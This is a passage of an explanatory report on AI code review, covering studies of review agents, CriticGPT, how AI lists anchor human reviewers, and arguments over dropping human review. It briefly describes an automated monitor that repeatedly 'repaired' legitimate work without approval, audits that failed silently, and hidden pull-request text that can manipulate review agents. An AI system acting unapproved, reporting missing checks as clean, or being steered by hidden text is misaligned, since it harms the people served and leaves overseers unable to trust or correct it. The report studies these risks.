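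A proof also covers only the parts of a system that someone has specified. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an engineer set a Claude agent to attack a version of zlib that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of the main theorems states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, which would also be true of a program that copied the data without compressing it. In more than 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a way to crash the archive reader, which had no proofs, and a serious memory error in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program uses.

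This is impressive evidence for proof where someone has applied it. But users also have to trust the proof checker and the software it runs on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. According to Lean (2026), several teams have also written independent versions of Lean's core proof checker, so users can check an important proof with more than one.

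### A healthcare platform and its silent checks

The healthcare platform in Ferris and Bonilla's case study had many layers of AI review but no formal proofs. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and examined six months of project records. The platform handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. An agent reviewed each change, and the operator could also start new agents to audit larger parts of the system. These new agents did not see the conversations in which other agents had built it. For difficult decisions, the operator consulted a council of models from several companies. Each model answered the same question without seeing the others' answers, and the operator decided what to do.

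When an agent confirmed a failure, it looked for similar problems elsewhere, and the team of agents added tests and written lessons for later sessions. Ferris and Bonilla compared the resulting checks with four outside sources that the operator had not used to build them: two lists of common web security risks, a list of dangerous programming weaknesses, and the security rules in US health-privacy law. The existing checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items (82%). That is a strong result for an operator without formal software training. It shows that the checks addressed most of the recognised concerns, but not that each check worked or that the platform was secure.

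The serious problems came from checks that seemed to be working. For example, the backup monitors checked only a proxy for a usable backup, and an audit stopped running without reporting a failure, which looked the same as a clean result. Similarly, in one of the benchmarks Farrag examined, the published tests contained checks that the testing program never ran.

Another monitor made the opposite mistake and treated legitimate long-running work as a failure. It repeatedly tried to repair the work, which disrupted the practice's operations. The false alarm did so much harm because the monitor could act without approval.

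Ferris and Bonilla studied one operator and one platform, and had no comparable platform without these checks, so they can't say whether the extra reviewers reduced the number of defects or whether another operator would have had the same problems. The operator had also helped create both the platform and its checks, which may have made the interviews too favourable, though Ferris and Bonilla compared them with the project records where they could.

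The documented failures still suggest some practical precautions. A check should record that it ran, and a report should count a missing result as a problem instead of leaving it out. An automated repair should have limited permissions until someone has confirmed the fault. Somebody has to restore a backup to find out whether it works.

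## What happens when review agents work on real pull requests?

Review agents now comment on public projects in large numbers, and GitHub records their comments and people's responses. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests written by coding agents, most of them since early 2025. At least one AI reviewer had reviewed 248,641 of these, or 8.8%. This number rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. Usually the same product had written and reviewed the code, although one product can run on several models. The count doesn't show how many of these changes a person also reviewed.

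Researchers have used records like these to measure how often developers act on an agent's comments, how often the changes are merged, and how quickly. These are much easier to measure than the number of failures a review prevented.

### 31,073 replies to CodeRabbit

CodeRabbit is a popular commercial review agent. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how developers replied to its comments in 239 open-source projects up to September 2025. They sorted 297 replies by hand and used GPT-5.1 to sort the rest. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, rejected 56.3%, and referred the other 7.3% to a colleague for discussion.

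The next table gives the reasons for the 17,500 rejections.

| Reason | Share of rejections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The problem didn't exist | 43.3% | A warning about an endless loop that the server already prevented |
| The developer had chosen a compromise | 23.7% | Missing error handling in a prototype |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% | Repetitive tests that the developer found readable enough |
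| The comment was outside the change's scope | 10.0% | A concern about styling in a change meant to reorganise one component |
| Somebody had already dealt with it | 4.7% | A library problem that already had an open issue |

The developers judged about a quarter of the comments they answered to be false alarms. CodeRabbit was wrong about the code under review in 43% of these false alarms, and about how the wider system was supposed to work in another 43%.

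These percentages cover only the 31,073 of 332,693 comments that somebody answered. A developer who didn't reply may have fixed the problem or never read the comment. Someone who agrees can just change the code, while someone who disagrees has more reason to explain, so the replies may exaggerate how often developers reject comments. The labelling rules may also inflate the rejection rate because they made rejection the default, so a reply that only asked CodeRabbit a question would normally count as a rejection.

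The choice of projects probably raises the measured acceptance rate. Lin and colleagues kept only projects that had addressed CodeRabbit by name in more than 20 pull requests, which leaves out most teams that tried it and gave up. They found that the acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years.

### Suggestions from agents and from people

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) compared agents with human reviewers, using 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Agents started 155,397 of the conversations, but only 928 of those were about code that an agent had submitted. The results are therefore much better evidence of how agents review people's code than of how they review code from other agents.

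More than 95% of the agents' comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers also made such comments, but in 31% of their comments on human-written code they were trying to understand the change, for example by asking why the author had removed something. In another 4% to 6%, they shared knowledge about the project. The agents rarely asked questions, and at least 85% of the conversations they started ended with their first comment.

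Reviewers on GitHub can also suggest replacement code that the author can apply directly. Authors adopted 56.5% of these suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from agents. But agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted changes. About 73,000 suggestions from agents went unadopted, compared with about 11,000 from people.

The gap in adoption rates probably exaggerates the difference in quality. Human reviewers wrote replacement code in only a fifth of their conversations, perhaps when the fix was small and obvious, while agents did so in more than half. Authors also often need a human reviewer's approval to merge, but can usually ignore an agent without consequences. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 of the agents' unadopted suggestions and found that the author had fixed the problem in a different way in 24% of cases, and that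 the agent's code was wrong in 29%.

A broader measure counts any related change to the code, whether or not the reviewer wrote replacement code. By that measure, 47.6% of people's reviews of human-written code led to a change without further discussion between people and agents, compared with 24.5% of agents' reviews.

The study compared 111 measurements of the code before and after each of 8,985 adopted suggestions. The changes in nine of these measurements differed significantly between agents' and people's suggestions. Agents' suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines, compared with 0.09 for people's. Agents' suggestions also slightly increased cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many separate paths run through the code, while people's slightly reduced it. These differences are tiny for a single suggestion but could add up over thousands. None of the measurements counted bugs, and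 the increases don't necessarily mean that agents made the code worse, since handling a case that the author forgot often requires an extra path.

### Atlassian's reviewer

The most favourable field results come from the software company Atlassian. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a year in which the company used its own review agent on more than 1,900 internal repositories. The agent wrote over 54,000 comments.

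The agent works in three steps. First, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes comments using the code change, its description, the related Jira issue and Atlassian's review guidelines. GPT-4o-mini then removes comments that don't fit the change. Finally, a small model removes comments that developers are unlikely to act on. Atlassian trained this filter on more than 50,000 earlier comments, each labelled by whether it had led to a code change. People still make the final decision on every pull request.

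Atlassian reports that developers changed the code after 38.7% of the agent's comments, close to the 44.5% for human reviewers' comments. It also reports that the median time to complete a pull request fell by 30.8% and people wrote 35.6% fewer review comments.

This is good evidence that developers find many of the comments worth acting on. The fall in human comments is harder to interpret. The agent may have made the same points first, which would save people work. Or people may have read the code less carefully because an agent had already reviewed it, which would weaken the human check.

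### An accepted comment and a prevented failure

An overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of how many bugs an agent catches, because developers also accept comments that have nothing to do with bugs. According to Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, developers acted on similar shares of comments about readability, bugs and maintainability (36% to 43%). Similarly, developers accepted 36.5% of CodeRabbit's comments about what the code did and 35.8% of those about how easy the code would be to maintain. Atlassian's filter adds to the problem because it selects comments that developers will act on, and a comment suggesting a clearer variable name can pass as easily as one reporting a serious bug.

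A comment about a real bug prevents a failure only if nobody else would have caught the bug in time and the bug would have caused trouble in use. Suppose an agent makes 100 comments and developers act on 39 (every number in this example except the 39 is invented). Of those 39, 13 concern real bugs, and tests or human reviewers would have caught six of the bugs anyway. If four of the remaining seven are in code that no customer ever runs in the way that triggers them, the agent has prevented three failures. Those three could easily justify the cost of the agent, especially if one would have shut down a service, but the acceptance rate would still be 39% if the agent had prevented none.

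The rate can also make an agent look worse than it is, since a developer may dismiss a correct warning and find out later.

### Why merge rates are misleading

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked at what happened to pull requests written by coding agents. They started with 3,109 that had received review comments. Their main comparison covers the 2,456 that had comments but no formal approvals, change requests or dismissed reviews.

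| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only agents | 281 | 127 (45.2%) | 98 | 56 |
| More agents than people | 117 | 74 (63.2%) | 17 | 26 |
| Equal numbers | 604 | 369 (61.1%) | 128 | 107 |
| More people than agents | 278 | 189 (68.0%) | 41 | 48 |
| Only people | 1,176 | 804 (68.4%) | 254 | 118 |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that review agents cannot effectively replace human reviewers. That may be true, but these merge rates are weak evidence for it, because nobody assigned the reviewers at random. Maintainers are more likely to comment on a change they want. If they have no interest in it, a review agent may be the only one that comments, and the change goes unmerged whatever those comments are.

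An example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose projects merge 80% of the changes they want and 20% of those they don't, and the reviewer makes no difference. If people comment on 80 wanted changes and 20 unwanted ones, 68 of the 100 will merge. If agents alone comment on 42 wanted changes and 58 unwanted ones, about 45 will merge. These are almost exactly the rates in the table, even though the reviews in the example had no effect.

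Some evidence suggests that projects choose which changes to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agent-written changes to tests but only 25% of agent-written bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rate stayed between 8% and 14% for every type of change. Projects seem to focus review on the agent-written changes they consider risky, so changes that get different kinds of review probably differ before review begins.

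Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that useless comments led contributors to abandon their pull requests. In 60% of the 98 pull requests that only agents reviewed and that closed without merging, fewer than a third of the comments raised what the study counted as an important problem. But they didn't make the same count for the 127 that merged, so those may have received equally useless comments. Some of the "review agents" were security scanners, including the one that had commented on the most closed pull requests.

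A higher merge rate isn't always better, either. A reviewer who correctly stops a bad change lowers it.

### Faster decisions on a million pull requests

The team that compared agents' suggestions with people's also followed projects over time. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It divides each project's history into three periods: before any generative AI reviewer, after the first language-model reviewer, and after the first agent that could look up other parts of the project or run tools.

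The results depended on how a project had adopted AI review. In the 46% of projects that adopted it gradually, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines. It fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days in the 32% that made little use of AI review until agents arrived and then adopted them quickly. It hardly changed in the remaining 22%, which had adopted the earlier language-model reviewers heavily.

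Dividing by the size of the change makes these gains hard to interpret. If a 100-line change and a 200-line change each take one day, the first counts as 10 days per thousand lines and the second as five. In the two groups that sped up, reviews involving agents more often covered large changes, so some of the improvement may come from larger pull requests. The study also compares each project with its own past, when programming differed in many other ways.

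The paper reports that review became faster without becoming better, but it measured quality by counting "review smells", which are warning signs in the review process, rather than bugs. The six smells are a decision that takes more than two days, a change of more than 500 lines, more than three rounds of requested changes, a missing description or link, no reviewer, and one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. At least one smell appeared in 69% to 76% of human-only reviews and, for most kinds of review involving AI, in 78% to 94%.

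The last sign accounts for most of the difference. It appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of reviews involving agents. A team that has one agent review everything will show this sign automatically. Relying on one reviewer is risky because that reviewer's blind spots affect every change, but the higher percentage isn't evidence that more bugs got through.

The review conversations are a better reason for concern. In the fastest kinds of agent review, the agent usually posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. If the agent had checked the fix thoroughly, this saved time without weakening the review, but otherwise the project may have merged a fix that nobody had checked thoroughly.

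### What a randomised trial would measure

A randomised trial would avoid the selection problem by assigning each change to a type of review at random. People alone could review one group of pull requests, and people with an agent could review another. An agent alone could review a third group, limited to low-risk changes. The researchers would then follow the merged code for months, trace each failure to the change that caused it, and record how serious the failure was. The people tracing failures shouldn't know how the change was reviewed. The trial should also measure the time people spend, including time on false alarms.

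A trial to test whether review agents prevent later failures would have to be large. Suppose 5% of changes cause a later failure without an agent and 4% do with one. A trial would need about 6,700 pull requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Developers might also learn from the agent's comments and write better code in the group without one. Assigning whole teams to one group or the other would reduce that problem but require even more pull requests.

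Comparing the first two groups would show whether an agent is a useful supplement to human review. Justifying it as a substitute would require showing that the agent-only group had no more failures than the human-review group, within a margin chosen in advance. Failing to find a significant difference wouldn't be enough, because a trial that is too small may miss a real difference.

Atlassian ran a large controlled experiment to test whether its review agent did better with more context about the pull request. According to Atlassian's *improving code reviewer with pr context*, the experiment covered 15,616 reviews of customers' pull requests in four groups over one week in March 2026. In an earlier trial on 34 internal reviews, the share of comments that led to a code change rose from 45.9% to 59.3%. Experiments like this can improve a review agent, but they only compare versions of it, so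 they can't show what would have happened without it. A week is also too short for many failures to appear.

### False alarms and curl's bug bounty

Curl closed its reward scheme for security reports after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, which shows how much work false alarms can create. These were reports from outsiders about existing code, not comments on pull requests, but the problem is similar. An AI system can write a convincing report in minutes, and then someone who knows the code has to find out whether it is true. The reward also gave people a reason to submit reports they hadn't checked.

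In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes that the scheme shut down completely on 1 February 2026. In March, the project went back to receiving reports through HackerOne, a service for handling them, and found that the bad ones had largely stopped. By April, nearly every report showed signs of AI use, but most were very good. The share describing a confirmed vulnerability had risen to 15% or 16%, at least as high as in 2024, and more of the rest described ordinary bugs.

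When asked what curl had done to cause this, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Closing the reward scheme may also have discouraged careless reports. But developers from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better tools were the main cause.

The field studies of pull requests mostly describe older tools, so their findings may be out of date. The CodeRabbit data ends in September 2025, and the Atlassian reviewer in the year-long study used a model from 2024. Current review agents may raise far fewer false alarms, although reports that somebody chose to submit aren't directly comparable with automatic comments on every change.

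Better reports did not reduce the work for curl's maintainers, because reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. If 100 reports once contained five real vulnerabilities, twice as many reports at the new confirmation rate would contain about 31. The number without a confirmed vulnerability would also rise, from 95 to 169, and somebody would still have to check each one. Maintainers can close a false report once it is refuted, but a real vulnerability also needs a fix, a new release and a public warning. *High-Quality Chaos* predicts that this will further overload maintainers, and that some projects will struggle unless more people help.

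## Would a human reviewer do better, and do the two work well together?

Review agents and people both miss defects, so a fair comparison needs a detection rate for each. Programmers have formally reviewed code for half a century, but there are few good measurements of how many defects they find.

### What people find on their own

Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspection at IBM in 1976. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes six stages: planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. A pull request usually gets a much lighter review, in which one or two colleagues read the change when they have time. The share of defects that Fagan's inspectors found is therefore little evidence of how many those colleagues find.

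Monperrus also summarises two studies of the lighter kind of review at Microsoft. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that developers reviewed code mainly to find defects, but their comments were mostly about style, small improvements and what the author had intended. Czerwonka and colleagues (2015) concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic, and were more useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. Neither finding measures the share of bugs that reviewers catch. If most changes are sound, even a reviewer who caught every bug would write mostly about other things.

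Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and asked 29 developers to review them. Without AI, the developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Most of the problems made the code harder to maintain but didn't affect its results, so this isn't purely a detection rate for bugs. The programs were also short and easy to understand, and people may do worse on a large change to an unfamiliar system. In the small TiCoder study, developers without the tool's help correctly judged only 40% of AI-written code.

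### What a person could add to an agent

CRBugBench can't supply a human detection rate, because by design reviewers had caught half of its bugs and missed the other half. But Claude Opus 5's detection rates, 79.6% for the caught bugs and 64.2% for the missed ones, allow an estimate of what a person could add. If human reviewers catch a share h of all bugs, then

share caught by at least one of them = h + 0.642 × (1 − h)

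share caught only by the person = 0.204 × h

| Human reviewer alone | Agent alone | Both together | Only the human catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| 50% | 72% | 82% | 10% |
| 70% | 75% | 89% | 14% |

At these rates, the agent finds more bugs than a person who catches half of them, but removing the person would mean missing another 10% of all bugs. Yang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, also conclude that people should stay involved, because the agent missed 20% of the bugs.

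The table is only a rough guide because the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found. The table also assumes that the person reviews the code as carefully as before and isn't influenced by the agent's comments. Experiments on people and AI critics working together cast doubt on that assumption.

### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

OpenAI ran an early and influential experiment of this kind, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback, not to build a tool for pull requests. In this training method, people rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. If the raters overlook a bug, the model learns that buggy code earns a good rating. OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to help raters notice bugs.

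The training relied mainly on planted bugs. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, added subtle bugs, and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs from being too easy, OpenAI asked them to choose ones that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The rest of the training worked like this:

1. The model writes several critiques of the altered code, each of which quotes passages and comments on them.
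2. The contractor ranks three critiques together with their own description of the bug. They also rate whether each critique catches the planted bug, covers the other serious problems, and avoids invented bugs and nitpicks.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the rankings.
4. Further training adjusts the critic so that its critiques score highly with the reward model.

Planting bugs made the rankings more reliable, because contractors agreed more often when they knew about a real bug. A critic trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

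### Finding more and inventing more

A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. OpenAI found a way to adjust this balance without retraining the critic. A search procedure makes the model quote a passage and comment on it, then repeats this from the most promising drafts until it has 28 critiques. It then picks the one with the highest total:

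total = reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

The number λ sets how much the search favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.4. The search adds λ to the score for each quoted passage. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search picks the short critique. With λ = 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training.

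### Critics, contractors and teams

OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors then judged the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On code with planted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80% of the time, and it caught substantially more of the bugs than the human reviewers did.

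The judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on natural errors, which ChatGPT had made by itself. The lead may have been smaller because these bugs were easier for people to spot. An earlier rater had already found every one. The judges also considered how accurate, concise and useful a critique was, so the 63% isn't a detection rate.

McAleese and colleagues say the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they did not know some libraries well and some bugs were difficult. They accept that some people could surely have beaten the model. The code was also short and was not part of a larger project, so the test gave no advantage to reviewers who have maintained a system for years.

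Other contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had already written. They often kept or deleted its comments, but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. The contractors in these teams therefore mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments, which improved precision but hardly raised the detection rate.

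### Flawless answers, reconsidered

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor decided that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers.

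The 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general, so the figures don't show that the critic made people four times as good at finding bad answers. If the critic flagged 250 of 1,000 answers, contractors would downgrade 60, as many as in a second look at all 1,000 without critiques, but they would have to reread only a quarter of the answers. If it flagged 500, they would downgrade 120. Some contractors may also have lowered a rating because the critique was persuasive rather than correct.

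Later work has moved from short pieces of code to whole projects. After CriticGPT, OpenAI built a reviewer that can explore a project and run code. But most of the newer benchmarks test the agent alone, so they can't show how its comments affect the person reading them.

### Starting from the AI's list

Tufano and colleagues designed their experiment to find that out. Each developer reviewed three programs, one under each of three conditions, and the researchers compared 24 reviews per condition. For one program, the developer worked unaided. For another, the developer started from a GPT-4 review and could keep, change or delete its comments or add new ones. For the remaining program, the developer started from a review that pointed out every planted problem. The researchers had written that review themselves but told the developers that it came from an AI.

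Developers reported an average of 11.8 problems when they started from GPT-4's review, compared with 7.7 when they worked unaided. But the median share of planted problems they found was 50% either way. GPT-4's review already included 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers added very little. It missed, for example, a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. Most of the additional problems it reported were minor.

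The formula for two reviewers shows how many more problems the pair may have been able to find. If GPT-4 misses 58% of the problems and a person misses 50%, and their misses are independent, together they would miss 29% and find 71%. Even with a correlation of 0.5, they would find about 59%. The experiment was too small to settle the matter, though. Within its margin of error, GPT-4's review could have raised a 50% detection rate to about 66% or lowered it to about 33%.

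The developers' comments support the idea that GPT-4's list narrowed their attention. They commented on 484 different lines in the unaided reviews and 371 in the reviews that started from the list, where they mostly stayed near the places it had marked. This influence, called anchoring, differs from over-trust, in which a person accepts a false comment, because an anchored developer can judge every comment on the list correctly and still miss a bug that isn't on it.

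Starting from a list of review comments didn't save the developers time, even when the list was perfect, because they still had to check each comment against the code. It didn't make them more confident either.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own, but developers may not like that. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a tool that gave its review at the start with one that waited for questions. Developers generally preferred getting the review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment doesn't show that getting the review first helped them find more bugs.

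If a much better agent's list already contains 72% of the bugs, a reviewer who merely accepts the list will do better than most people working alone. But such a reviewer adds almost nothing to the detection rate, and the 10% of bugs that only a person would have caught may be missed.

### Do reviewers trust AI-written code too much?

Reviewers could also be too trusting of the code itself when they know that an AI wrote it. Recent experiments mostly found wariness instead.

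Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 125 people two fixes for each of four real security flaws, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked them to choose the better one. They then falsely told participants that a person had written one of the fixes, and let them change their minds. Some participants switched to the fix labelled as human, and some said they distrusted AI. Most ignored the labels, but 111 of the 125 were master's students, so experienced reviewers might react differently.

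In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. Humans had written all the code, but some passages carried a label naming a fictional AI tool. Participants looked longer at the labelled passages. On one complex 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%.

Many participants said they read AI-written code more thoroughly, but the distance their eyes jumped between points hardly changed. Short jumps are a sign of close, line-by-line reading. The extra time may still have helped. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs, but didn't measure how many bugs their own participants found.

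Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written pull requests. When still unsure about a change, 44% said they would block it if an AI had written it, compared with 19% if a person had. These figures are self-reported, and the eye-tracking results are a reason to treat self-reports with caution.

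Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues (2026) in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. That matters for generated code because agents tend to write more than they need to. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified were consistently longer than the reference fixes.

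An AI label doesn't seem to make people careless. Difficult code and an incomplete list of problems to check look like greater risks, and both get worse when reviewers are short of time.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

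| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The fall in the rate of human review was almost entirely in reviews with comments. At these rates, people commented on 390 of every 1,000 pull requests in early 2025 and left 110 unreviewed. For every 1,000 pull requests then, there would later be 3,100, with people commenting on about 650 and leaving about 990 unreviewed. People were commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number without human review had grown ninefold.

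The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found no problems, but reviewers seem unlikely to have given each pull request the same attention when they had more to review.

Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Perhaps the missing human reviews had rarely caught serious problems, or the automated reviews caught them instead. Reverts may also be too crude a measure. They don't count defects that developers fixed in another way or haven't noticed, and He and colleagues say that they also miss service incidents and poor maintainability.

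The company's bug-fix data is less reassuring. As developers used AI more, their bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The study doesn't show whether these pull requests fixed old bugs or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is weak evidence against a surge of new bugs. The results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely but don't rule out a slower decline.

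People are also paying less attention to reviews elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people still reviewed about 80% of open-source pull requests with no trace of AI, but wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every type of pull request. Larger changes could account for some of that. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that nobody else reviewed or commented on 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that people who did take part were often instructing the agent, not judging its work. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much checking people did.

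### The case against mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues from trends like these that agents should replace mandatory human review. The paper reports no new experiment. It claims that agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply, and that people who review agents' code can't keep pace and provide only an appearance of assurance. Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. People would also step in when an agent reported that it was unsure.

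The claim about pace has the best support. At the company that doubled its output, each reviewer's load also doubled, and automated review filled much of the gap. Hiring more reviewers could help, but it would offset part of the company's gains.

The claim that people approve generated code without real scrutiny is only partly right. Monperrus supports it with a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which predates coding agents. Newer evidence is mixed. Silent approvals became more common at He and colleagues' company, but AI-written pull requests there drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. A separate problem from careless review is that many AI-written changes on GitHub get no human review at all.

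Monperrus may well be right that the best agents now find defects better than a typical human reviewer. Claude Opus 5 found most of the bugs in CRBugBench that human reviewers had missed. That result supports adding the agent, but whether to drop the person depends on the bugs that only the person would catch and how much time it takes to find them. Monperrus cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. Nobody has a comparable figure for the failures those hours prevent, so the claim that human review is no longer worth the time remains a guess.

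Review also spreads knowledge. Monperrus suggests that agents can write an explanation whenever a change merges, but accepts that teams may lose the informal conversations where people learn from one another. In Zhong and colleagues' large comparison of review conversations, human reviewers often asked about the author's reasons, and agents rarely did. Written explanations are a weak replacement for human review because nobody has to read them, whereas a colleague reviewing a change has to understand it before approving it.

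The proposed safeguards have weaknesses too. Monperrus recommends guarding against missed defects by requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes through. But in his N-version experiment with Ron and Baudry, programs written by different agents often failed on the same inputs. Calling in a person when an agent is unsure won't help with a bug that the agent confidently overlooks, as every model did with the misleading change to Selenium. Monperrus also acknowledges that text hidden in a pull request could manipulate a review agent, and that no complete defence exists.

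Replacing human review could still be reasonable for routine changes that are easy to undo. A team that wants to do this should compare later failures with and without human review, as in the randomised trial described in the previous section, and not rely on reverts alone.

### Information or a signature

A human approval is evidence that a change is sound only if the person is less likely to approve a defective change than a sound one. In the earlier example, an AI reviewer passed 967 changes, 67 of them defective. If a person then rejects half of the defective changes and none of the sound ones, the chance that an approved change is defective falls from 6.9% to 3.6%. If the person checks only the agent's comments and approves everything else, the chance stays at 6.9%, however many people do the same. Their approval may still matter legally, because it makes somebody responsible.

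A person is most likely to catch what the agent missed when they know something it doesn't, such as what a customer meant by an ambiguous request or how the old system behaved. They don't always have to read the code. The healthcare operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study tried each change and could judge whether it suited the practice. Even a written prompt can help. Seven of Khojah and colleagues' 32 participants compared the code with the prompt to see whether the AI had produced what was requested.

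Wang and colleagues point out that passing tests aren't independent evidence if an AI wrote both the tests and the code. A reviewer can get independent evidence by working through a few critical cases by hand. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents said this kind of reasoning was sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one.

Reviewers who write down their own concerns before reading the agent's comments are less likely to look only where the agent looked. This takes time, so a team with too many changes may do better to review the risky ones properly than to approve everything quickly.

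A team can use OpenAI's method to test whether its human reviewers catch bugs that the agent misses. It can plant realistic bugs in copies of past changes, including some bugs that the agent missed, then mix these with sound changes and send them all through the usual process with the agent's comments attached. If reviewers approve the changes with missed bugs as often as the sound ones, their review adds no protection against those bugs.

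## What do rules for medicines and banking require a person to check?

Most software companies can decide whether a person has to approve a change. Drug makers and banks have less freedom, because a regulator may later ask who approved something and what that person checked. Few of their rules mention AI reviewers, so the duty to check an AI's work usually follows from older, more general rules about who is responsible for a product or a decision. Lawyers', consultants' and researchers' interpretations of these rules for AI are often sensible but don't have the force of the rules.

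### A drug maker and its AI agents

A 2026 case shows how an old rule can apply to AI, although the case involved documents rather than code. On 2 April, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to the owner of a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI.

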